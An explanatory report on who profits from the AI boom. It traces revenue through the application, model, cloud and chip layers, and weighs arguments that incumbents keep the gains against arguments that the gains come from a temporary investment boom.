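# How cloud providers, chip suppliers and advertising platforms profited from the AI boom, and whether it can last

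## How money moves through the AI industry

The AI boom is the surge in spending on artificial intelligence that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the profit so far has gone to companies that were already large. They include the cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet; Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI models; and Meta and Google, which make most of their money from advertising. By mid-2024, Nvidia had become the most valuable company in the world, according to IDC (2026). Some analysts expect these firms to keep their gains, some expect the gains to end with the investment boom, and others think the money will pass to the companies that build AI models or to the people who use them.

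### The layers

Analysts usually picture the industry as a stack of layers, with companies in each layer buying from those in the layer below. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) names four main layers. Applications are products that do tasks for end users, such as assistants and agents. Models are the trained systems those products run on. Infrastructure means data centers, cloud computing and their power supply, and hardware means processors, memory and networking equipment. The paper sorts business relationships, rather than companies, into these layers. This is sensible because one company can occupy several. Google designs chips, runs data centers, trains the Gemini models and sells finished products built on them.

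Programmers pay for subscriptions to Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor sends many of their requests to models run by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude, and pays for the use. Those payments can use up the entire subscription fee. Newcomer reported at one stage that heavy users on flat-rate plans were costing Cursor so much in payments to Anthropic that its direct costs exceeded its sales. The research firm Sacra estimates that Cursor reached about $4 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) in May 2026. Cursor had begun to cover its direct costs only shortly before then, by using its own model and routing work to cheaper ones.

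Anthropic in turn spends much of its revenue on computing. According to its filing for a stock market listing, it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Computing and infrastructure consumed 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The share then rose to about 58% in the third quarter, or $9.9 billion, according to Sacra, and Anthropic blamed expensive short-term capacity. These figures cover research and training as well as answering customers.

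Much of this money goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports revenue of $46.0 billion for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in July to September 2026, and $30.7 billion for Google Cloud. Both figures include revenue from outside AI, such as Google's office software. Newer companies called neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips. The best known, CoreWeave, had quarterly revenue of $3.7 billion, nearly all of it under contracts that require customers to pay whether or not they use the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*).

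Cloud providers buy accelerators, chips that quickly do the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's data center sales came to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) attributes $60.1 billion of this to hyperscale customers, the companies with the largest data centers, and $47.5 billion to other AI clouds, industry and enterprises. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also design their own chips, called Trainium, Maia and TPU, so part of their hardware spending does not go to Nvidia.

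TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures Nvidia's processors, while SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. TSMC's revenue for July to September was $46.7 billion, and about half of it was net profit (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the supply chain further, through design software and the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, down to electricity and mined minerals.

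### What happens to $100

Each company in the chain reports everything its customers pay as revenue, including the part it passes on to suppliers. Adding up the companies' revenues therefore counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose a customer spends $100 on an application. The application's maker pays a model developer $60, and the developer pays a cloud provider $30 for hosting. The three companies report a total of $190 in revenue, though the customer spent only $100.

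The table extends the example to hardware. Suppose $15 of the hosting fee goes toward chips, and the chip designer pays $4 to the foundry and memory makers. All the shares are illustrative.

| Layer | Receives | Passes down the chain | Retains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Application | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Chip designer | $15 | $4 | $11 |
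| Foundry and memory makers | $4 | – | $4 |
| **Sum** | **$209** | | **$100** |

Only the amounts in the last column, which economists call value added, add up to what the customer spent. They are not profit, since each company still has to cover staff, electricity and other costs out of what it keeps.

Anthropic and OpenAI record some cloud sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic model through a cloud provider's marketplace, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by roughly 6 to 10%, too little to explain the gap between the two companies' revenues.

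Correcting for double counting greatly reduces estimates of the industry's total revenue. In *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the AI economy, Newton (2026) put the annualized revenue of model developers at $91 billion to $95 billion and that of application companies at $50 billion to $70 billion. Subtracting the roughly $25 billion in fees that applications pay to developers, he arrived at $116 billion to $140 billion, though many of the inputs are his own estimates. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) counted only sales to businesses, used only figures of audit quality, and arrived at $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion. The research firm Gartner's headline figure for the AI market is far higher, at $1.478 trillion. Double counting alone cannot explain so wide a gap, and the estimates also measure different things.

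In one quarter Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about as much as the low end of Newton's estimate of what users pay for AI in a year. AI revenue has grown quickly since he made the estimate, but the comparison still shows that users' payments cannot be the main source of the money reaching the chip industry. Newton distinguishes between money that enters the AI economy from outside and money that only moves between its layers. The outside money includes users' payments, funds from venture investors and lenders, and the profits that large technology companies make in older businesses and spend on data centers. He puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle at about $235 billion in 2024 and $431 billion in 2025, with some $775 billion planned for 2026. Users have not yet made most of the payments that would justify this spending.

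### Advertising

Meta and Google also earn money from AI indirectly, through advertising. Advertisers pay to reach potential customers, and the platforms use AI to decide who sees which advertisement.

The platforms sell most of this space by auction, and a better prediction can raise the price. Suppose a shop earns $20 on each sale, and two in every 2,000 people who see its advertisement buy something. Showing the advertisement once is worth up to 2 cents to the shop. If the platform finds a better-matched audience, in which three in every 2,000 buy, each showing is worth up to 3 cents. Because advertisers bid against each other, the platform gets part of the extra cent. AI can also choose posts and videos that hold people's attention longer, which creates more space to sell.

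Meta reports its income from AI as advertising revenue, with no separate line for AI. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much of its growth AI caused, whereas Anthropic's sales are all AI sales. Meta's AI costs are easier to see. It buys accelerators largely for its own use, so its advertisers' money goes to hardware suppliers without passing through a model developer or a cloud provider.

### Profit and cash: a $10 billion data center

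During a building boom, companies often report rising profits while their cash falls. In a hypothetical example that leaves out interest and tax, a cloud provider spends $10 billion on a data center, opens it at the start of the year and rents it out for $4 billion a year.

The $4 billion is *revenue*, and the $10 billion is *capital expenditure*, which is money spent on assets that last for years. Accountants spread the charge against profit over the years the assets should remain useful, and each year's portion is called *depreciation*. With a useful life of five years, depreciation is $2 billion a year.

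| $ billion | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 | Five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Electricity, upkeep, site staff | −0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Depreciation | −2.0 | −2.0 | −10.0 |
| Gross profit | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Sales, research, administration | −0.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Operating profit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Cash from operations | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Capital expenditure | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
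| Free cash flow | −7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what the company sold, here 1.4 out of 4.0, or 35%. *Operating margin* is the share left after all running costs, here 25%. *Free cash flow* is the cash the business brings in minus capital expenditure. Depreciation does not reduce it, because the company already paid for the assets when it bought them. Profit and free cash flow differ by $8 billion in the first year, but each totals $5 billion over five years.

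The gap between operating profit and free cash flow widens as the company grows. If it opens two more such data centers in the second year and four more in the third, its operating profit rises from $1 billion to $3 billion and then $7 billion, while its free cash flow falls from minus $7 billion to minus $11 billion and then minus $19 billion. Amazon is a real example of spending ahead of income. From July to September 2026, its capital expenditure, including warehouses, was $77.3 billion, while AWS revenue was $46.0 billion.

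The profit figure also depends on a guess about how long the AI chips will last. With a useful life of four years, depreciation in the example would be $2.5 billion and operating profit would halve, even though no cash would have moved. This is why investors argue over the chips' useful life.

Nvidia counts a chip sale as revenue when it delivers, while its customer spreads the cost over five years or more. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, for a gross profit of about $87 billion. After operating expenses of $9.2 billion, its operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. Newton points out that the difference in timing between sellers' revenue and buyers' costs lifts their combined profits while spending grows. When spending falls, the sellers' profits drop at once, and the buyers keep recording depreciation on earlier purchases.

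### Who counts as an incumbent

Here, an incumbent is a firm already established in its market before ChatGPT appeared. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia clearly qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic do not, although both existed by then. Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023, totaling $41 million.

Some companies fit less neatly:

- **Oracle** has sold database software for decades but is a latecomer to renting out AI computing on a large scale. Newton reports that OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay it. Oracle is an incumbent in software, then, but in AI hosting its position is closer to a neocloud's.
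- **Broadcom** is an old chip company whose AI business depends on helping others design custom chips, among them Google's. It passes the test, but its gains may come at Nvidia's expense.
- **TSMC** was the leading foundry long before the boom and, by Newton's count, makes more than 90% of all AI chips. It earns money whether Nvidia or a custom design wins.
- **Memory makers** are established too, but they sell a product that buyers can largely get elsewhere, and their profits swing with shortages. SK Hynix went from an operating margin of 16% in its 2022 fiscal year to minus 24% in the next. Newton's latest figure, for a twelve-month period, is 53%.
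- **Neoclouds** such as CoreWeave are newcomers, even where an incumbent has invested in them or rents their capacity.

### Revenue, profit and market value

People who say a company is "winning" from AI may mean that its sales are growing, its profits are growing, or investors value it more highly. One of these often happens without the others.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, yet the company made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss, which also includes financing items and taxes, was $80.7 billion. Of that, $72.4 billion came from non-cash accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Such revaluations can also raise a company's reported profit. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Rijo found that in a single quarter Amazon booked more income from its stake than from its whole advertising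 business. Operating profit excludes such gains, so it is a better measure of what a company earns from selling computing or chips.

AI can raise both sales and costs for established software companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the cost of running AI models reduced the gross margin of Figma, which makes design software, from about 92% to 86% during 2025. Later, in a quarter when Figma's revenue rose 48%, its shares fell about 16%. The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* attributed the drop to investors' worries about AI costs.

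Market value is the price of all of a company's shares. It reflects the profits investors expect in future years more than those of the last quarter, so it can fall even when a company reports record results. Nvidia's shares lost about 13% after the company announced record revenue and profit in November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). An accounting investigation by the US securities regulator and changes in Nvidia's leadership were also in the news, so the fall can't be attributed to the chip business alone.

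## The case that established firms keep the gains

In its latest quarter Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent model developers, both made operating losses. People who expect the established firms to keep the gains from AI point to this contrast. They argue that rivals can match an AI model within months, but can't quickly match the data centers, customers and cash needed to sell one.

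| $ billion | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Operating profit a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% | 36.0 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | 45.9 | 50% | 38.0 |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 40.6 | 32% | 31.2 |
| – Google Cloud only | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36% | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 201.9 | 28.1 | 14% | 17.4 |
| – AWS only | 46.0 | 17.8 | 39% | 11.4 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% | – |
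| OpenAI (adjusted) | 10.0 | −10.9 | −109% | – |

Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25, 2026, and the others' on September 30. Microsoft's figures come from its *FY27 Q1*, and Nvidia's and Amazon's from their results announcements (2026). Alphabet's come from its earnings report, as reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its loss in an amended filing for its stock market listing, which Rijo summarized in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

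OpenAI's numbers are less solid. They come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal described and exclude $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including that pay brings the quarter's loss to $13.5 billion.

Most of the profits in the table include business that has little to do with AI. Nvidia's profit comes closest to a pure AI figure, since data centers brought in 93% of its revenue. Microsoft's profit includes Windows, Xbox and Office, and the company does not disclose the profit of Azure, its cloud service. In *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, Haranas (2026) lists $40.6 billion for Azure beside the profits of AWS and Google Cloud, but explains that this is the profit of a wider segment. Azure supplies less than half of that segment's revenue.

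About three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue comes from Google Services, which is mostly advertising. AWS and Google Cloud also rent out ordinary storage and databases. Alphabet's annual reports exclude the cost of developing its general AI models from the cloud segment, so Google Cloud's reported profit is higher than it would be if the division paid for all the AI it sells.

Comparing profits with those of a year earlier excludes much of what these firms earn from older businesses. Nvidia's quarterly operating profit rose by $41.5 billion, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together added about $28 billion. Google Cloud accounted for $7.5 billion of Alphabet's $9.4 billion increase, and AWS for $6.4 billion of Amazon's $10.7 billion. Some of this growth would have happened without AI, but the timing and size of the increases suggest that AI caused most of it.

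### Teece's theory of who profits from an invention

High profits during a boom do not show that the same firms will earn them later. People who expect established firms to keep the gains often draw their argument from the economist David Teece. He asked in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why companies that invent a successful product so often lose out to companies that follow them.

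One of his cases was the CT scanner, which uses X-rays to build images of the inside of the body. The British company EMI introduced it in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training, repairs and technical support to use such a complicated machine, and EMI had little experience providing these in the United States. General Electric already sold medical equipment to American hospitals and soon brought out its own scanner. EMI left the scanner business within eight years of launching its machine in America.

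Teece's explanation starts with how easily others can copy an invention, which he called the *appropriability regime*. Strong patents or a well-kept secret let the inventor keep the profit. Where copying is easy, the profit depends on *complementary assets*, the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, a sales force or repair shops. Anyone can buy generic assets at the going price, but the owners of specialized, scarce ones can demand a large share of the profit.

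Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service, and the computing and staff behind it cost $40. If two developers offer equally good models but only one data center has room to run them, the developers bid against each other for the space until nearly all of the $60 surplus goes to the data center's owner. If there is only one good model and two half-empty data centers, the owners bid against each other and the developer keeps the surplus. Under Teece's theory, then, established firms keep the gains only while good models are less scarce than the assets that go with them.

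Some evidence suggests that good models are becoming easier to get. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers use many companies' models through one account. In a single quarter, Amazon added new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, and two Chinese developers that publish models for others to run, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most companies using several of them, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍's account of his October earnings call. Jassy has an interest in this outcome because Amazon earns money whichever model its customers choose.

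Data centers are the complementary asset that best fits the theory. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. Its sales were growing, but owners of scarce capacity took the profit. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. The owners' advantage is limited, however, because capacity is scarce only until someone builds more, and newcomers such as CoreWeave and other neoclouds have shown they can raise the money to build it.

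Customer contracts are another asset that developers lack. Microsoft's business customers have contracted to pay it $677 billion that it has not yet earned, and AWS has a similar backlog of $578 billion. Companies that already keep their records and software with a cloud provider save time and money by running AI there too. But the backlogs overstate the providers' hold on ordinary businesses, since model developers signed some of the largest contracts. OpenAI alone has promised AWS more than $100 billion.

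Established firms can also offer AI to people who already use their products. Google adds it to Search, and Microsoft adds it to Office. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users and that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Having existing users is an advantage, though ChatGPT became the best-known AI product without being added to an older one.

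Of these assets, data seems to help least in selling models. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a search engine or a social network. Records of what people click on and buy are more valuable to Meta's and Google's advertising businesses.

### Economists' forecasts of a concentrated industry

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's two questions to generative AI. They asked whether firms can control the knowledge behind their innovations, and whether a newcomer needs specialized infrastructure and skills that established firms can ration. They concluded that a few large firms would probably dominate because they control these complementary assets, even as the models improved quickly. They expected established firms to restrict entry and leave newcomers in subordinate roles.

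The paper also describes two ways to avoid this outcome. Governments could break up complementary assets or help smaller firms share them. Or a "rogue" technology giant might give models away and work with smaller companies to weaken its rivals. Meta was the obvious candidate in 2024, when it was releasing its Llama models for others to download.

Events since then support about half of the forecast. Cloud computing has stayed concentrated. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas, spending on cloud infrastructure rose 55% in a year, to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the combined share of AWS, Microsoft and Google fell only from 62% to 61%. The three firms lost less share to newcomers than they did to each other, with AWS losing three percentage points and Google gaining three.

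The forecast about newcomers has been less accurate. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion is higher than Google Cloud's $15.2 billion a year earlier. Amazon sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because its customers ask for them, which gives the developers some bargaining power. Both developers depend on the large firms for computing and, in part, for capital, but "subordinate" no longer accurately describes their place in the market.

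Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by the world's central banks, reached similar conclusions by studying the whole supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) counted training data as a fifth layer, beside hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. They then asked what shapes competition in each layer, and found several of the same forces at work:

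- *High fixed costs.* A company has to pay for a data center or a training run before it serves its first customer, which keeps out firms that can't raise the money.
- *Economies of scale.* Large firms spread those costs over more customers, so each customer costs them less.
- *Network effects.* Some products become more useful as more people use them. Programmers prefer tools that many other programmers already know, for example.
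- *Rapid technological change.* This can help newcomers overtake an established firm, but it also forces everyone to keep buying new equipment.

The first three favor large firms, while the fourth could favor either side. Gambacorta and Shreeti also found that large technology companies were spreading from one layer to the next, partly by investing in other firms. Their paper *Big techs' AI empire* cites an estimate that these companies supplied nearly 67% of the capital that generative AI firms raised in 2023, and 33% for AI firms of all kinds. Such stakes partly protect the established firms if profits move to the model developers, though other shareholders would keep the rest of the gain. The estimate covers the year when Microsoft greatly expanded its investment in OpenAI, and a few large deals can dominate such a total.

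A BIS bulletin of February 2026 compared the 20 most valuable AI companies and found large American firms, including Nvidia and Apple, active in every layer of the AI supply chain, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a list of the most valuable companies will consist mainly of large, established ones, and a company can be active in a layer without making money there.

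### An early forecast by investors

Matt Bornstein, Guido Appenzeller and Martin Casado, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reached a similar view in January 2023, long before there were many company accounts to study. In *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, they judged that infrastructure companies were the biggest winners so far and were taking most of the money, with Nvidia perhaps the biggest winner of all. They wrote that application companies were growing quickly but had trouble keeping customers and earning good gross margins, and that most model developers had yet to sell on a large scale.

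The essay's view of infrastructure has held up very well. Nvidia's data center sales were $3.8 billion in the last full quarter before the essay appeared. Four years later they were $107.6 billion, about 28 times as much. The essay's warning about applications also proved correct for Cursor, which long struggled to cover the cost of the models it used. Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado estimated that developers spent about half of their revenue on cloud computing. Anthropic's share was 48% in the second quarter of 2026, though it had been far higher a year earlier.

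The remark about model developers is out of date, since they now sell on a very large scale. The investors were mostly describing the market of early 2023, so they deserve only partial credit as forecasters. They saw no lasting advantage for any layer, and thought it unclear whether a few firms would dominate in the long run. Their essay supports the claim that infrastructure earns the first profits from AI, but gives much less support to the claim that infrastructure will keep earning them.

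### The precedent of the computer revolution

The history of computers suggests the opposite. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001), Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic studied how computers affected the value of American companies. In 1972 all listed companies together were worth more than the country's yearly economic output. By 1974 they were worth about 45% of it, and the ratio stayed low for roughly a decade before it rose to new highs.

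Hobijn and Jovanovic argued that investors had realized by about 1973 that information technology would transform business and that established companies would be slow to adopt it. Share prices fell at once because investors expected other companies to earn the future profits. Those companies did not yet exist or had not yet sold shares to the public, so the stock market did not include their value until they listed in the 1980s and 1990s. Takeovers could have forced badly run companies to change sooner, but takeovers were too rare until the mid-1980s.

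Hobijn and Jovanovic found that the industries that later invested most in information technology had suffered the largest falls. This is evidence against the obvious rival explanation, the rise in oil prices that began in 1973. Their account is therefore plausible, though the decade's high inflation and weak growth could also have contributed.

People who expect a different result from AI give two main reasons. The first is the cost of entry. Microsoft and Apple began with very little money in the 1970s, whereas Amazon alone plans capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026. The second is that today's large technology companies already have the customers who will use AI, and have adopted the technology early. The established companies that Hobijn and Jovanovic studied lost value because they were slow to adopt new technology, whereas Jassy says Amazon installs an AI chip every 14 seconds.

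The cost of entry keeps out startups with little money, but OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enough to compete. Existing customers are a better defense for established firms, at least in cloud computing, where market shares have barely moved.

Investors' current confidence is weak evidence that Nvidia and Microsoft will keep their gains. If investors expected newcomers to displace these companies, the theory implies that their shares would already be low. But share prices were also high in 1972, just before the fall, when IBM and Xerox were among the most admired companies. It also matters which companies count as established. Hobijn and Jovanovic studied the whole stock market, which consisted mostly of companies that used computers. The closest equivalents today may not be the suppliers of AI but software makers such as Figma, whose shares have fallen on worries about the technology.

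Suppliers can lose their lead too. Teece listed IBM's personal computer as a success for a late entrant with strong complementary assets. IBM had a famous brand and a large sales force, and its machine quickly became the standard. But IBM bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, and other manufacturers were soon making compatible computers. Within about a decade, most of the profit from personal computers was going to Microsoft and Intel. IBM's assets were valuable in 1986, but they stopped being scarce once any manufacturer could sell a similar machine. Microsoft's software then became the part buyers could not replace.

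### What the executives forecast

Cloud executives say that demand still exceeds what they can build. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, wrote on LinkedIn that its revenue could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that it could eventually become a trillion-dollar business. He said that companies prefer to run AI near the data and software it works with, and that AWS already hosts most of these. In his account, customers who use more AI also buy more storage and ordinary computing, and AWS can invest the proceeds in new services that attract more customers.

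Jassy made the same forecast for 2027 and 2028, and gave AWS five to ten years to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue. AWS's revenue in its latest quarter was equivalent to $184 billion a year. Two years of 40% growth would bring that to about $361 billion, and AWS would then need three more years at about the same rate to reach $1 trillion within five years. Over ten years, it would need growth of about 14% a year after 2028, which a large cloud company could achieve without unusual luck.

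The forecast for the next two years has some support. AWS grew 39.3% in the third quarter, so Garman expects growth to accelerate only slightly, though on a much larger base. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reports that in July Jassy said Amazon would be short of capacity throughout 2026 and probably in 2027, and called existing demand for 2028 "striking". If he is right, the pace of construction will limit growth more than demand will. In an earlier statement on Amazon's website, Jassy wrote that customers had already committed to using a substantial part of the capacity the company was paying for in 2026. He cited OpenAI's promise of more than $100 billion, though OpenAI, which now loses more than it takes in, still has to keep that promise.

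Microsoft used to charge for its AI assistant, Copilot, mainly by the number of employees with a subscription. It now also charges by use, and the number of customers paying this way rose more than 75% in one quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that as AI agents take on more valuable work, companies will pay for them out of the budgets for that work, so their spending will depend on the value the agents produce. Microsoft's revenue could then grow far beyond the limit set by the number of office workers. Charging by use would also give customers a reason to compare prices, since every task would appear on the bill.

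Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading on the day it reported its results. In *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, D'Innocenzio (2026) linked the fall partly to worries about cash. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, and the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Jassy told investors that Amazon could afford the spending and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

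## The case that the gains come from a temporary investment boom

Much of the money that Amazon spends on data centers becomes revenue for chip makers, builders and equipment suppliers. People who think the gains from AI are temporary argue that these suppliers are profiting from a construction boom, and that their profits will shrink when customers have built enough or investors stop funding more construction.

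People who hold this view can still believe that AI is useful. In *AI's $600B Question*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in June 2024, the investor David Cahn wrote that AI would create a huge amount of economic value. He expected the losses to fall mainly on investors, while new companies would benefit from cheap computing.

### How chip sales can fall while AI use grows

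Suppose a cloud company with 100 AI servers expands to 200 in the first year and 250 in the second. It buys 100 servers in the first year but only 50 in the second. Its supplier's sales halve, even though the cloud company has 25% more servers than a year earlier and may be using all of them. Economists call this the accelerator principle. Investment depends on how fast demand is growing, so it can fall while demand is still rising.

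Old servers also wear out or become obsolete. If the company replaces a fifth of its existing fleet each year, the fall in sales is smaller:

| Servers | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| In use at the start of the year | 100 | 200 |
| Bought to expand | 100 | 50 |
| Bought as replacements | 20 | 40 |
| **Supplier's sales** | **120** | **90** |
| In use at the end of the year | 200 | 250 |

Sales now fall by 25%. Replacement sales give chip makers some protection that makers of longer-lasting equipment lack, although a customer short of cash can run its old servers for another year. Better chips can reduce sales too. If each new server does the work of two old ones, the company needs only 25 new ones to add the capacity of 50 old ones.

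If Nvidia's sales fell, its profit would fall by a somewhat larger percentage. If its latest quarterly revenue halved while its gross margin and operating expenses stayed the same, operating profit would drop 56%, from $77.5 billion to about $34 billion. Lower prices would make the drop larger.

No such fall is expected in 2027. The large cloud companies are forecast to raise their combined capital expenditure from about $700 billion this year to more than $1 trillion next year, 董 reported in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来*, an article about Andreessen Horowitz. But companies can change their plans, and the example shows that they can do so without losing any customers.

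### Cahn's $600 billion question

Cahn wanted to know how much people would have to pay for AI to justify the purchases of chips. His calculation has three steps:

1. Start with Nvidia's expected sales at an annual rate. His total implies about $150 billion in June 2024.
2. Double it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data center. Buildings, energy and backup generators make up the rest. This gives $300 billion.
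3. Double it again, because the companies that use the chips need to make money too. With a gross margin of 50%, they must sell $600 billion of services to cover $300 billion of costs.

He then subtracted the revenue AI might plausibly bring in. He allowed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six others, including Oracle and Tesla. That comes to $70 billion. Even after adding a few more companies, he found a gap of about $500 billion, up from $125 billion in his first version of September 2023. OpenAI, which then accounted for most of the industry's revenue, was taking in $3.4 billion a year.

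*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) put the total at $1.5 trillion as of July 2026. Cahn checked this figure by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centers that year. Nvidia has grown since then, and using its latest quarter would bring the total to about $1.7 trillion.

According to the 2026 essay, each of these totals is what one year's equipment must earn over its whole life, so it isn't comparable to a single year's revenue. But every year of building adds another requirement, and Cahn's four annual totals since 2023 add up to about $3 trillion. If each year's equipment earns its share evenly over five years, which is a simplification, the industry would need to earn about $630 billion in 2026.

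Newton estimated that users pay $116 billion to $140 billion a year for AI. The gap between spending on AI equipment and what users pay is large, but smaller than these figures suggest, because Meta and Google use many of their chips to improve advertising and search, and some of the equipment is not yet running.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, which is roughly what Cahn's 2024 essay allowed for the entire industry. His required total was about 176 times OpenAI's annual revenue in 2024, while his July 2026 total was about 14 times what the two developers now earn. The gap has grown in dollars but shrunk considerably in proportion to revenue. Cahn now sees a clearer path to earning back the investment because of AI coding.

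His forecast for the chip market was less accurate. He wrote that the chip shortage had ended, that computing was becoming a commodity, and that growing stockpiles would eventually reduce demand. Nvidia's quarterly sales have since more than tripled, and computing is scarce again.

### Covello's $1 trillion problem

Jim Covello, head of global equity research at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, made a different argument in the same month. He doubted that AI could do anything valuable enough to cover its cost. In an interview in the bank's *Top of Mind* (2024), he estimated that companies would spend more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next several years, and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve.

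Covello argued that earlier technologies succeeded because they were cheap from the start. Amazon could sell books for less than Barnes & Noble because it had no shops to maintain. AI, by contrast, replaced low-wage work with very expensive machines. His team found that AI could update the data in the team's financial models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He also thought costs might not fall quickly. Intel's chips became cheaper because Intel had to compete with rivals such as AMD, and Nvidia had no comparable rival.

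He added that even successful users of AI might not profit from it. If one company cuts its costs with a new tool, its competitors can buy the same tool, and competition then turns the savings into lower prices.

Covello nevertheless told investors to keep their shares in chip makers, power companies and the large cloud providers, because bubbles can take a long time to burst. He guessed that enthusiasm might begin to fade within 12 to 18 months if no important uses appeared. He expected companies to keep spending as long as their profits held up.

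Covello's investment advice was good, and he was right that Nvidia could keep its prices high. Spending passed his $1 trillion figure sooner than he expected. The five largest spenders will reach about $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026 alone if they carry out their plans. But he was wrong about how useful AI would become. He said that no cost-effective application existed and doubted that the technology would ever reason well enough to replace much human work. Anthropic now takes in $17.0 billion a quarter, mostly from businesses that pay by use and can stop when the results aren't worth the price.

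*‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two years later, Covello admitted he had underestimated consumers' interest in AI. He had also expected cloud companies to cut their spending if their shares did badly, but they increased it instead. Yet he was more convinced than before that returns were poor. He said that many companies were losing more money on AI than two years earlier, and that chip makers were prospering at the expense of everyone who bought from them, whereas in the earlier cycles he had followed, they did well when their customers did.

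The companies' accounts support only part of the argument that the gains come from a temporary investment boom. Amazon's free cash flow is negative, but AWS and Google Cloud have greatly increased their operating profits. The argument fits OpenAI better.

Covello now prefers the shares of cloud companies to those of chip makers. He sees three likely outcomes, and thinks the cloud companies win in two of them. He presumably reasons that they will earn a return if AI pays off, and can cut their spending and recover their cash flow if it doesn't. Those cuts would reduce chip makers' sales, so an end to the boom could hurt Nvidia much more than Microsoft or Alphabet. Microsoft and Alphabet would still have to write down equipment they no longer needed.

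### The argument in 2026

AI revenue is growing quickly, but the technology writer Ed Zitron argues that the boom itself creates much of the demand. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, Zitron (2026) attributes the vast majority of AI revenue and of recent growth in cloud computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. He calls the two companies "unprofitable, unsustainable" and says they depend on tens of billions of dollars of outside money each year, some of it from the cloud companies that they then pay for computing.

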